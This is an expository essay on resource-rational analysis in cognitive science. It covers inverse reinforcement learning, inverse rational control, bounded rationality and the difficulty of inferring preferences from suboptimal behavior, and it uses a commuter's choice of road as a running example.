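# Resource-rational analysis: explaining suboptimal behavior by limited computation instead of false beliefs

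## What are the ways of explaining a mistake as rational?

Resource-rational analysis is an approach in cognitive science, with close relatives in economics and computer science, that explains behavior as the best use an agent can make of limited time, attention and memory. It addresses an awkward fact. People and animals make mistakes, often the same ones over and over, while the standard theory of rational choice describes agents who always take the best option open to them. A scientist can conclude that the theory is simply wrong about people. Or she can keep the theory and look for a *rationalization*, meaning a set of values, beliefs and computational limits under which the behavior is the best the agent could do. (The word carries none of its everyday sense of a lame excuse.)

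A commuter can drive to work by two roads, and on 27% of days she takes the slower one. She may wrongly believe that the fast road jams often. She may have an accurate picture of the traffic but find that comparing the roads each morning isn't worth the effort, so she goes by habit or by whichever lane she happens to be in. Or she may like the slow road because it runs along the river, in which case she is making no mistake, and an observer who assumed she only wanted to save time was wrong about her goal.

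Anyone who wants to help the commuter, or to predict what she will do next year, needs to know which explanation is right. If she has a false belief about traffic, accurate figures would correct it. If she already knows the figures but has no energy to think about them at seven in the morning, they won't help, and she needs a person or an app to compare the routes for her. If she chooses her route because she loves the river, she needs no help.

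### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

Stating these explanations exactly requires some mathematics. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two research traditions that arrived at nearly the same mathematics, one in economics in the 1980s and the other in computer science more than a decade later.

A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ gives the payoff to an agent from taking action $a$ when the world is in state $s$. Economists call it utility. For the commuter, a natural first guess is minus the number of minutes on the road. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes each action in each state, so the observer's whole record of the commuter comes down to one number, $\pi(\text{slow}) = 0.27$. A *Markov decision process* combines a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a rule $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for how likely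 each next state is, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) A rational agent chooses the policy that maximizes its expected total reward:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\; E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

It helps to have a symbol for the value of a single action, on the understanding that the agent acts well ever after:

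$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

For one drive with no aftermath, $Q$ is just the expected reward of taking that road.

Often the agent cannot see the state. When the commuter sets off she does not know whether there is a jam four miles ahead. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process the agent receives only hints: an observation $o$, such as a radio report or a row of brake lights, which occurs with probability $O(o \mid s)$ in state $s$. The agent keeps a *belief* $b(s)$, the probability it gives to each state, and revises it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation:

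$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} p(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

It then acts on the belief in place of the unseen state, and $Q(s,a)$ becomes $Q(b,a)$.

So "belief" covers both what the commuter thinks about today's traffic ($b$) and what she thinks about how the roads work in general (her versions of $p$ and $O$). The false beliefs that matter here are errors about how the roads work in general. If she overestimates how often jams occur, she can weigh the evidence from brake lights correctly every morning and still make mistakes repeatedly.

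There is a snag. In almost every such process, as Rawat and Rust point out, the best policy picks one action in each state with certainty. If the fast road is better, the commuter ought to take it on 100% of days, and 73% is already a puzzle. Modelers usually deal with this by assuming *softmax choice*, under which better actions are more likely but never certain:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

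As the scale $\sigma$ shrinks toward zero, the agent always takes the best action, and as $\sigma$ grows, the choice becomes random. With two roads, only the difference between their values matters. If the agent takes the slow road 27% of the time, the fast road is better by $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$ in units of $\sigma$, however many minutes one $\sigma$ is.

The traditions disagree about what the randomness is, and the question remains open. In the economists' reading, every choice is optimal and looks random only because the agent responds to things the observer cannot see, such as a parcel she has to drop off by the river on some mornings. Much of the machine-learning literature instead gives the agent a direct bonus for varying its choices. The Bayesian method that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007 treats the randomness as error in optimizing. Apart from a detail in how the agent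 values the future, the same formula therefore describes a commuter who never errs, one who likes variety, and one who makes mistakes.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* runs the machinery backwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds a good policy. The inverse problem starts from recorded behavior $D$ and looks for the reward function behind it. In the Bayesian form,

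$$P(r \mid D) \;\propto\; P(r) \prod_{t} \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_r$ is the softmax policy of an agent with reward function $r$, and $P(r)$ is how plausible that reward function seemed beforehand. Typically a program proposes a reward function, solves for the policy that follows from it, compares that policy with the record, adjusts and repeats. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is, as it happens, about choosing roads. Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and reported a 16–24% improvement in the quality of recommended routes.

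Many of these methods assume that the people in the data have correct beliefs about how the world works, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Suppose a commuter takes a slower road because she overestimates the traffic jams on the faster one. A method that assumes her beliefs are correct will instead infer that she prefers the slower road.

### False beliefs or costly thinking

On the false-belief account, the commuter maximizes expected reward, but takes the expectation over her own picture of the world, $\hat p$, which differs from the truth $p$:

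$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; E_{\pi,\hat p}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad \hat p \neq p$$

On the limited-computation account, her picture of the world is right and thinking has a price. She chooses among ways of deciding, $h$ (habit, a quick glance, a careful comparison), each with a cost $C(h)$ in the same units as reward:

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h}\; \Big( E_{h,p}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - C(h) \Big)$$

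Computer scientists call this second problem rational metareasoning. It is the problem of choosing which computations to perform to get "the highest possible sum of rewards with a limited amount of computation" (*Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*). An agent that solves it is *resource-rational*.

Suppose the slow road takes the commuter four minutes longer. Taking it on 27% of days then adds 0.27 × 4, or a little over one minute, to her average daily drive. If comparing the roads each morning would burden her more than that extra driving, it is rational to skip the comparison, even if it would always give the right answer. This explanation works only if she has something to work out each day, because if she already knew that the fast road was always faster, she would have no comparison to make and no effort to save.

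The third possibility is that the observer has the wrong reward function. The commuter maximizes expected reward under the true $p$, but her reward function $r'$ differs from the $r$ the observer wrote down, so her choice only looks like a mistake. This explains her behavior without giving her false beliefs or limiting her computation. These explanations can all be true at once. Real commuters are presumably a bit misinformed, plan a bit less than they could, and value things the observer left out, such as a view of the river.

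### Inverse rational control

The most fully worked-out form of the false-belief account is *inverse rational control*, which neuroscientists developed to interpret animal behavior in experiments. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) introduced it with a foraging task. An animal can visit either of two boxes or rest at a spot between them. Food appears in each box and disappears from it at random, out of sight, and a color on the box gives an unreliable hint about whether food is inside. Walking and pressing the button that opens a box both take effort.

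1. Write down a family of internal models, one for each setting of a list of parameters $\theta$. The agent knows how the task works but may have the numbers wrong: how quickly food comes and goes, and how informative the colors are. The list also includes the agent's private costs for walking and pressing. The true numbers, $\phi$, are known to the experimenter.
2. For every $\theta$, solve the partially observable decision process and find the policy $\pi(a \mid b;\theta)$ that would be optimal if $\theta$ were true.
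3. Compute how probable the animal's recorded actions are under that policy. The experimenter cannot see the beliefs that led to the actions, and so averages over the beliefs the animal may have held.
4. Search for the parameters that make the record most probable, $\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \ln p(\text{record} \mid \phi, \theta)$.

Both beliefs and rewards come out of the fit, which sets the method apart from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. (A recent description in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) has it attributing suboptimal behavior to a misspecified reward function alone, which is only half of it.)

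Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated forager that they had given false beliefs. Food appeared in the first box with probability 0.15 per time step, but the agent assumed 0.2. Food vanished at a rate of 0.05, but the agent assumed 0.1. One helping of food was worth 1 to the agent, each press reduced its reward by 0.3, and each step of walking reduced it by 0.2. The agent chose by softmax with a scale of 0.2, so when the values of two actions differed by 0.2, it picked the worse one 27% of the time, just like the commuter. Using 5,000 time points, the method recovered parameters close to the agent's and tracked its changing beliefs about the boxes. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), the journal article on the same approach, reports similar success with simulated neural activity as well as simulated behavior.

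With discrete boxes, a computer can solve the whole problem again for each candidate $\theta$. This is harder for steering through space, because positions, speeds and actions all vary continuously. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) and a 2020 paper of the same title by Kwon, Schrater and colleagues instead train a neural network that takes $\theta$ as one of its inputs. Each training episode uses a new $\theta$, so the trained network holds an approximately optimal policy for every member of the family. Fitting an animal then only requires adjusting $\theta$ by gradient ascent on the likelihood. Their test case was a virtual-reality task called "catching fireflies", in which a target appears briefly and the player has to steer to where it was, judging its own speed from the flow of texture on the ground,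 and stop close enough to earn a reward. The experimenter sees the path but not the player's noisy sense of its own motion, so Kwon and colleagues average over 50 simulated versions of what the player may have sensed. Here too the fit recovered the parameters used to simulate the behavior, and in the 2019 experiments almost all of them fell inside the 95% confidence intervals.

Kwon and colleagues describe the agents they have in mind as "rational but not optimal", meaning that their actions are best according to their own model of the world but not best in the world as it is. The tests above are not evidence that animals fit this description, because they all used artificial agents from the same family that the method searched. These tests are evidence only that the fitting works if the assumption holds. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) provide suggestive support for living animals in *Internal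 models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*. They studied rhesus monkeys operating a brain-machine interface, a device that turns neural activity directly into movement. They estimated from the neural activity how each monkey expected the device to respond, and the mismatch between this expectation and the real device explained roughly 65% of movement errors. This estimate required recordings from the brain, which an observer of commuters would not have.

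### What the false-belief account assumes about thinking

Inverse rational control assumes that the agent solves its own model perfectly. In the foraging model, pressing a button and walking both reduce the agent's reward, but working out whether to press does not.

That is a lot to assume, because the exact belief update is intractable in general, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge, and they needed deep reinforcement learning even to approximate a rational animal. Rawat and Rust cite a lower bound showing that, for any algorithm, the worst-case work of solving a decision process grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables that describe it. A defender can reply that the animal need not calculate anything, since long practice may have given it good habits for the task, and animals can learn the firefly task. This seems fair for a well-trained monkey but less convincing for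 a person facing a new problem.

These models do include some limits on thinking. Wu and colleagues sort the agent's beliefs into a fixed number of bins, because an animal would struggle to tell 70% confidence from 80%. Kwon and colleagues have their agent summarize its uncertainty with a simple bell curve. But the modeler sets these limits in advance. The agent never weighs the extra computation a finer belief would require against the reward it would bring, which is central to the resource-rational account. Kwon and colleagues list both bounded rationality and wrong internal models as possible sources of suboptimal behavior, but they fit only the wrong internal models.

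If an animal errs only because thinking takes time and effort, the method will still return a best fit, but that fit can explain the errors only through false beliefs, odd preferences, or a large softmax scale. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that their best-fitting policy is optimal for the fitted parameters by construction, and that with real data a fit does not show that the animal's policy belongs to the model class.

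### When several explanations fit equally well

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. *Degeneracy* is a failure of identifiability in which several rationalizations fit the same behavior equally well, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

Several explanations fit the commuter's 27%, because we can infer from it only that the gap in value between the roads equals one $\sigma$. If the fast road saves four minutes, the commuter might know this but compare the roads carelessly, with a $\sigma$ of four minutes. They might instead compare the roads more carefully, with a $\sigma$ of two minutes, but think jams cancel half of the saving. Or they might be just as careful and know the true saving, but value the river view at two minutes. More mornings of data would not distinguish these explanations.

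Longer sequences of decisions do not remove the difficulty. With two states and two actions, Rawat and Rust's formula gives 11 parameters for discounting, rewards and beliefs together, but the policy has only 2 free numbers. They also point out that setting the reward to the logarithm of the choice probabilities fits any softmax behavior. If we set the commuter's reward to $\ln 0.73$ for the fast road and $\ln 0.27$ for the slow one, and $\sigma$ to 1, the fit is perfect, but we learn nothing about her.

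Researchers can separate beliefs from rewards by assuming part of the answer. In professional tennis it is reasonable to treat the reward as known, since a server wants to win the game. This let Anderson and colleagues estimate what servers believe about their own serves, and they attribute the players' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs. Daptardar and colleagues similarly call the joint inference of rewards and beliefs ill-posed in general, but solvable for a sufficiently constrained model. Even then, different combinations of beliefs and rewards can produce similar behavior. In Wu and colleagues' foraging results, an overly hopeful estimate of how often food turns up went together with a higher estimated penalty for pressing the button, and the two errors largely canceled. A second agent built from these estimates pressed, walked and waited about as often as the original.

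These problems arise even in models where thinking has no cost. Adding a cost of computation introduces another unknown, which might make it even harder to infer what the commuter values. But it might not, because the cost also restricts what an agent can sensibly do. For example, people should take more care when more is at stake. Researchers don't yet know whether computational costs make the degeneracy worse, or whether experiments can distinguish costly thinking from false beliefs. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work has adapted either tradition's methods to make this distinction.

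A roadside sign with live travel times may not distinguish the misinformed commuter from the careless one. The misinformed commuter learns that the fast road saves four minutes, not two, and by the softmax formula her share of slow days drops from 27% to about 12%. But the sign also makes comparing the roads easier, and if it halves the careless commuter's $\sigma$ from four minutes to two, her share also drops to about 12%. The river lover's share stays at 27%. A printed log of last year's drives might distinguish the first two better, because it corrects false beliefs about the roads without making each morning's comparison easier.

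## How can errors and heuristics be the best use of limited computation?

Several fields separately arrived at the idea that an agent can do well by stopping before it finds the right answer. In 1955 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that a sensible way of deciding must suit both the limits of the mind and the structure of the world. He thought it could be rational to *satisfice*, or take the first option that is good enough. For example, suppose someone choosing among seven gambles hopes to win at least $5, and every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75. She can take it without looking at the remaining five. This was the start of *bounded rationality*. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, complain that many psychologists later used the term loosely, without specifying the limits or working out what behavior should follow from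 them.

Statisticians and computer scientists defined rationality under limited computation more exactly, because they had to build working systems. The statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary rationality from a "Type II" rationality that also takes into account the time and effort spent thinking. From the late 1980s, the AI researcher Eric Horvitz studied how programs should reason when time may run out. This work led to the idea of the *value of computation*, which is how much a calculation improves the decision, minus a penalty for the time and computing power it uses. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard for whole programs. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the same machine could run would do better. Some program always meets this standard, because the comparison includes only programs the machine can run.

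In psychology, John Anderson's *rational analysis* (1990) predicts behavior from the best solution to a problem, given the environment in which people face it. He and Robert Milson had already applied this approach to memory. In their model, an optimal memory keeps information available if the person will probably need it again, based on how often and how recently she has used it. It stops searching when the likely benefit no longer justifies the effort. The model correctly predicted how frequency, recency and the spacing of practice affect recall. But Anderson told modelers to assume as few computational limits as possible, so the approach could explain few of the mistakes those limits cause.

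Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) joined the two lines of work in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* and named the result resource-rational analysis. Like Anderson, they start from the problem and its ideal solution. They then ask which procedure a mind with limited resources should use to approximate that solution.

### The formula

The previous section wrote the limited-computation account as a choice among ways of deciding, each with a cost. Lieder and Griffiths give the fuller version. For a brain $B$, the resource-rational heuristic is

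$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \Big( E\big[u(\text{result}) \mid h\big] - E\big[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)\big] \Big)$$

Here $H_B$ is the set of procedures that this brain can run, and $u(\text{result})$ is the utility of the judgment or choice a procedure produces. The cost depends on how long the procedure takes ($t_h$), how much mental capacity it uses ($\rho$), and how much utility the person would have gained by using that time and capacity for something else ($\lambda$).

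The brain's limits therefore enter twice. The set $H_B$ excludes procedures that the brain can't run at all, while the cost term penalizes those it could run but that take too long. Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes, who had published a very similar method in 2009, point out that the cost term is often redundant. If the world keeps changing while a person deliberates, slow thinking already loses her reward, so subtracting a cost for time would count the loss twice. A separate term is necessary only for effort that she feels but that has no effect outside her head, and an observer can't see such effort directly.

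A person can satisfy this formula without solving it. In the economist George Stigler's 1961 model of shopping, the shopper herself weighs the time it takes to visit another store against the money she might save there. In Lieder and Griffiths's account, evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly done the weighing already, and the shopper just applies a simple rule. They also relax the formula, because nobody knows her environment perfectly. Under the relaxed version, the resource-rational heuristic is the one that does best on average over all the environments that fit the information a person has, including what her ancestors' experience built into her. So a heuristic can be resource-rational and still do badly in an unusual situation. The account is therefore not fully separate from the false-belief account, since a rule tuned to the wrong environment works very much like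 a false belief.

Griffiths and colleagues also score a single stretch of thinking, $c$:

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c) = E_{P(b \mid c)}\Big[\max_a E\big[Q(s,a) \mid b\big]\Big] - \text{cost}(c)$$

The agent thinks, ends up with a belief $b$, and takes the action that looks best under $b$. Thinking is valuable only because it might change which action the agent takes.

### One sample or seven

A small example illustrates each of the method's five steps. It is based on *One and Done?* (2014), in which Edward Vul, Noah Goodman, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked how many mental simulations a person should run before acting.

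The modeler begins by stating the problem and its ideal solution. Here a person makes a long series of choices between two options and earns one point for each correct choice. Ideally, she would always pick the option more likely to be correct.

Next the modeler specifies which procedures the person can use and how much time each takes. Suppose she can only draw *samples*. To draw a sample, she imagines one way things might turn out, with likelier outcomes coming to mind more often. Each sample takes one unit of time and points to the right option with probability 0.7. She draws some number of samples and chooses the option that most of them point to.

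The modeler can then find the best procedure in the set, which here means the best number of samples. That number depends on how long the decision-maker takes to act after deciding.

| Samples | Chance of being right | Points per 100 units of time, if acting takes 5 | Points per 100 units of time, if acting takes 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 11.7 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 9.8 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 8.4 | 1.52 |
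| 7 | 87.4% | 7.3 | 1.53 |
| 9 | 90.1% | 6.4 | 1.53 |

When acting is quick, a person earns the most by deciding from one sample. She is then wrong 30% of the time, and although thinking longer could cut her errors to 10%, she would earn less. When acting takes as long as drawing 50 samples, she earns the most with seven samples, slightly more than with nine.

The table leaves out even numbers because a second sample doesn't improve accuracy. If it agrees with the first, her choice stays the same, and if it disagrees, she has to toss a coin, so her accuracy stays at exactly 70%. An agent who considers only whether the next sample is worth taking therefore always stops at one, even where seven would be best. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed in 2005 that people do decide in this shortsighted way, one step at a time, because planning a whole course of thought is too hard.

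Thinking takes time that she could spend on other decisions. When acting takes 5 units of time, she can earn at most 0.117 points per unit, so drawing two more samples uses time in which she would have earned 0.233 points and adds only 0.084 to her chance of being right. If one decision in the series is worth ten points, the extra accuracy is worth ten times as much but her time is worth the same, so she should draw nine samples. But if every decision is worth ten times as much, so is her time, and one sample is best again.

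In the fourth step the modeler compares the predictions with what people do. People and animals that choose repeatedly between two options often pick each about as often as it pays off. This *probability matching* looks foolish because, if one option pays on 70% of trials and the other on the remaining 30%, always choosing the better one wins 70% of the time, while matching wins 58%. An agent who bases each decision on a single sample matches in this way. Griffiths and colleagues report that the best number of samples was surprisingly close to one across a wide range of realistic sampling costs. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gradually shift from matching toward always choosing the better option as the money at stake increases, which fits the theory qualitatively. If the experimenter raises the pay equally on every trial, however, the theory predicts this shift only if participants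 value their time by something outside the experiment.

The last step is to revise the description of the problem or the assumed resources, then repeat the analysis. Vul and colleagues assumed that a person can draw a perfect sample from her beliefs in one step, which may itself be a very hard computation. Griffiths and colleagues instead assume an easier procedure in which she starts from a guess, considers a small change and accepts or rejects it. In their revised model, she stops adjusting too early and so stays too close to the first guess, as people do in experiments on "anchoring". The modeler can stop when the predictions are good enough, or when the assumed limits are realistic enough that further changes would be ad hoc.

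The result depends a good deal on the second step. If each sample is right 70% of the time, taking one sample is better than taking three until acting takes about 16 times as long as drawing a sample. If the person may also stop early, once two samples agree, that threshold drops to about 11 times. Lieder and Griffiths summarize the 2014 analysis as favoring a single sample when acting takes at most three times as long as simulating. It would be unwise to rely on any of these figures, but in all of them one sample is better when acting is fast enough relative to sampling.

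### Can a modeler make any behavior look optimal?

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 2020 article with commentaries from other researchers and a reply by the authors. The most common complaint in the commentaries was that the fifth step gives the modeler too much freedom.

People make too little use of probabilities that an experimenter tells them. Dobromir Rahnev, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, points out that a modeler can explain this by assuming that people choose optimally but represent the probabilities in a distorted form. The same data would also fit people who distort the probabilities less but use a poor strategy. Rahnev concludes that claims about human rationality need models with no free parameters, in which the researcher has fixed each person's limits beforehand, and he notes that very few papers test such models. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist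 Gary Marcus go further. They argue that a brain's architecture constrains everything it does, so "optimal given the constraints" has no content unless the theory restricts what counts as a constraint.

Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that resource-rational analyses assume different constraints for different topics: time in studies of decisions, storage in studies of memory, and the number of variables in studies of reasoning. They would allow only a limit on how much information a mental representation can carry. Adam Sanborn and colleagues find the same problem within a single topic. People misjudge the probability of combined events, such as "rain and a traffic jam". In one theory, they average the separate probabilities, which copes well with mental noise. Another theory uses the mathematics of quantum probability, which needs less representation. In a third, people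 draw only a few samples, which saves time. Each is the best use of some limited resource, so we can't use the principle to choose among them.

Lieder and Griffiths concede much of this. They had already called the freedom to revise assumptions "a double-edged sword" that can make irrational behavior look optimal. They want researchers to measure the limits independently, for instance with tests of memory span or processing speed, and where that isn't possible, to judge a model by how well it predicts phenomena it was not built to fit. They welcome Bates's proposal for representations but point out that it doesn't cover how much computing a person can do with what she has stored. They fully agree with Rahnev's main point that a successful model can't prove that people are resource-rational, and that optimality is a way to narrow the search among countless possible mechanisms. They also allow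 that researchers may be leaving failed analyses unpublished, though they have seen no evidence of it.

This is a reasonable defense of the method, but it gives up a claim that made the method exciting. If optimality is only a search tool, a good fit does not show that a bias is a sensible use of limited resources. The 2020 article does make such claims in places, for example that people's ways of deciding "appear to be surprisingly resource-rational", and Rahnev is right to object to the slide from using optimality as a search tool to claiming that people are resource-rational.

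### Who finds the best algorithm?

If making a good decision is hard, finding the best way to make it should be harder. Lieder and Griffiths accept this and say that people may have to use heuristics to choose heuristics. The philosopher Matteo Colombo asks how anyone could then tell a mistake from a sensible shortcut. Rahnev raises a similar problem for scientists, who could identify the best strategy only by describing every environment that a person and her ancestors ever faced.

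Lieder and Griffiths judge the mechanism by its average performance over all the situations it has to handle. A resource-rational person will therefore sometimes act on impulse and at other times overthink, and neither counts against the theory on its own. They say evolution and learning find the mechanism. Wei Ji Ma, a neuroscientist, and Michael Woodford, an economist, are not satisfied with this, because a learner has only finite experience of her environment, and the environment may change. Lieder and Griffiths agree that a complete theory would have to explain how people learn to use their resources well.

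*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) studies how hard it is to choose the best action after seeing a signal. The decision-maker knows exactly how the signal is generated but has no table of how likely each signal is in each state of the world. For instance, an investor may understand how a firm prepares its accounts and still struggle to infer the firm's health from them. Liu fixes a small set of states, actions and payoffs, and asks whether any procedure can pick the best action for every possible signal-generating process in a time that grows no faster than some power of the length of the problem's description. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, such a procedure exists only if one action is best in every state, so that the signal doesn't affect the choice.

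Approximation helps less than one would expect. Suppose a commuter's right road is worth 1 to her on a given day and the wrong road 0.5. Taking the same road every morning guarantees her at least half the best possible payoff. Liu's second theorem implies that no fast procedure can guarantee her even 51% of it after every signal, even when only two signals are possible. But if she can tolerate occasional failures and the number of possible signals is not too large, she can simulate cases and take the action that did best in them. This gets her as close to the optimum as she likes, with whatever confidence she chooses.

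These are worst-case results, and most mornings are presumably not worst cases, but the results still strengthen the argument that limits on computation matter. The previous section noted that planning becomes very hard when many variables describe the world, and Liu finds that it can be hard even with only a handful of states, actions and signals. The results also qualify the appeal to evolution, because evolution can't supply a fast general method if none exists. It could supply something like sampling, and Liu offers the result partly as a justification for learning from samples. But Liu only sorts procedures into fast and slow, which doesn't help determine whether a person should stop at one sample or at seven.

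### Is optimality the right standard?

Davis and Marcus think everyday behavior contradicts the theory. People drive drunk, die taking selfies and forget to pull the ripcord of a parachute. They recognize hundreds of faces from high school but can't remember where they parked three hours ago. Mnemonic tricks can greatly improve a normal person's memory, so not all memory failures can reflect fixed limits of the brain.

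Lieder and Griffiths reply that single disasters don't refute a claim about averages, and that evolution may have shaped human memory for navigation and social life at the expense of remembering ten-digit numbers. The first point is logically sound, but the second is weaker because nobody has measured the ancestral environment it relies on, and a modeler could say something similar about almost any failure.

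Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues raise a stronger challenge with cases in which evidence moves people's judgments in the wrong direction, rather than too little. In an experiment published in 1975, C. Daniel Batson gave people who believed in the divinity of Jesus a fake news report of newly discovered letters showing that the Bible's authors had made up his divinity. Those who accepted the report as true then believed in his divinity more strongly. The other case is a version of the size-weight illusion. People lift a 250-gram box, then lift it together with two 30-gram boxes of the same size, and report that the single box feels heavier than all three together.

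To explain the box illusion, the paper proposes that a person estimates volume and density separately, pulls each estimate toward what is typical, and multiplies them. Whether this model produces the illusion depends on small differences in how far the modeler assumes each estimate moves. Suppose the typical object has the volume of two boxes and a density of 175 grams per box. If both estimates move halfway toward these values, the model gives about 319 grams for the single box and 348 for the stack, so the stack still feels heavier. If the volume estimate moves 60% of the way and the density estimate still moves half, the model gives 340 grams for the single box and 334 for the stack, so the single box feels heavier, as in the illusion. The model also doesn't involve limited computation. It attributes the error to expectations that don't suit these boxes, which makes it a false-belief account.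 For Batson's believers, the paper cites existing rational models of how beliefs polarize. Mandelbaum and colleagues had already objected that people in such models distrust the source of the evidence, whereas Batson's believers had accepted the evidence.

The philosopher Christopher Kalbach objects to calling such errors and heuristics rational. He argues that if questionable beliefs are fine when they don't affect important decisions, then someone who thinks the stars are fireflies stuck to the sky is using his mind well, and Galileo wasted his effort. Proponents of resource-rational analysis reply that it depends on what the person values. For someone who values knowledge above all, thousands of hours of astronomy can be resource-rational. But this also means that we can't call any amount of thinking irrational until we know what the thinker wants.

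### When the theory takes a risk

A resource-rational model can be proven wrong only if its assumptions about resources come from something other than the behavior it explains. Suppose our commuter loses four minutes whenever she takes the slow road, and each mental sample points her to the fast road with probability 0.73. If she decides on one sample, she takes the slow road on 27% of days, which matches the observed rate. Following the majority of three samples would save her about 22 seconds of driving a day on average, so stopping at one makes sense only if she minds each extra sample more than about 11 seconds of driving. A modeler who infers that figure from the 27% has only restated the 27%.

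We can test the model by measuring how long a sample takes her in a different task. If it takes two seconds, and a second of thinking bothers her as much as a second of driving, she should draw 11 samples and take the slow road on about 5% of days. She actually takes it on 27% of days, which would then be strong evidence against this version of the theory.

Some published work comes closer to this kind of test. Lieder and Griffiths describe a study by Howes and colleagues that predicted how many items people would choose to memorize from the penalty for misremembering, the capacity of their working memory and the time it takes to look up a forgotten item. In another study, Lieder and colleagues used a computer to derive the best strategy for choosing among several bets whose payoffs stay hidden until the player clicks on them. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely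 than the others, the computer found a strategy that no one had described before, which is to check only the payoffs for the most likely outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. A follow-up experiment found that people use this strategy for that kind of problem. The prediction could easily have failed, so its success is better evidence than after-the-fact explanations of known biases, however many there are.

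Even a correct model may predict little when the alternatives are almost equally good. In the table above, when acting takes 50 units, a person who draws five or nine samples instead of seven loses less than 1% of her earnings, and one who draws a single sample loses only about 10%. Evolution and practice would therefore do little to bring her to seven. Lieder and Griffiths say the method should not work well in such cases, in unfamiliar environments, or in situations that are rare or unimportant. They allow that at worst it might yield only "slightly less unrealistic as-if explanations" than the older theories of rational choice.

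Measuring how long a sample takes would not fully settle the commuter's case either. If it takes two seconds, she should still stop at one sample as long as a second of driving bothers her less than about a fifth as much as a second of thinking. Her 27% therefore fits equally well whether she hates the drive and finds thinking far more unpleasant, or hardly minds the drive and finds thinking only mildly unpleasant.

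## Does a cost of thinking make people's values harder to infer?

If we allow people to reason in any way, ties like the commuter's become so broad that any set of values could explain what a person does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this even for an observer who knows the environment and what the person does in every situation, so that watching her longer would not help.

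The observer wants to split her behavior into her reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her reasoning, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A pair $(p,R)$ is *compatible* with her policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

### Any values fit any behavior

Every reward function $R$ is compatible with every policy $\pi$, because the planner $p$ that outputs $\pi$ for every reward function satisfies $p(R) = \pi$.

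Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three extreme pairs, which look like this for the commuter:

- She has no desires at all (a reward of zero everywhere), and her planner produces her usual routine regardless.
- She wants exactly what she does. Her reward is 1 for the road she takes each day and 0 for the other, and her planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates everything she does. Her reward is $-1$ for the road she takes and 0 for the other, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

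(A policy in the paper picks one action in each state, so the 27% has to come from differences between days that the state records.)

An assistant that acts on a guess about a person's values could therefore do a lot of harm. The paper adapts a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that any policy the assistant follows does badly under some reward function that fits the person's behavior. Under that reward function, the policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward function.

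### Why simplicity doesn't help

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out these absurd-looking pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The extreme pairs are among the simplest explanations because they add only a line or two of code to the policy, which wraps it in a planner that ignores its input or in a reward function that gives a reward of 1 for following it.

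Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. In a sensible account of the commuter, she wants to save time and plans a little carelessly. Another account puts a minus sign in front of her reward function and has the planner flip the sign back before it starts. In this version she wants to waste time, but she is so bad at it that she usually saves time. Both accounts predict the same behavior, and the second program is barely longer.

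The argument reasonably assumes a programming language in which these small operations are short. The paper's claim that the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones is weaker, and the authors call it a conjecture. They reason that a sensible account has to state how strongly each bias acts, for instance why an irrelevant number seems to sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. The sign flip doesn't depend on this conjecture and is a serious problem by itself. The authors also try counting a program's running time, or limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward function alone, and find that neither change removes the problem.

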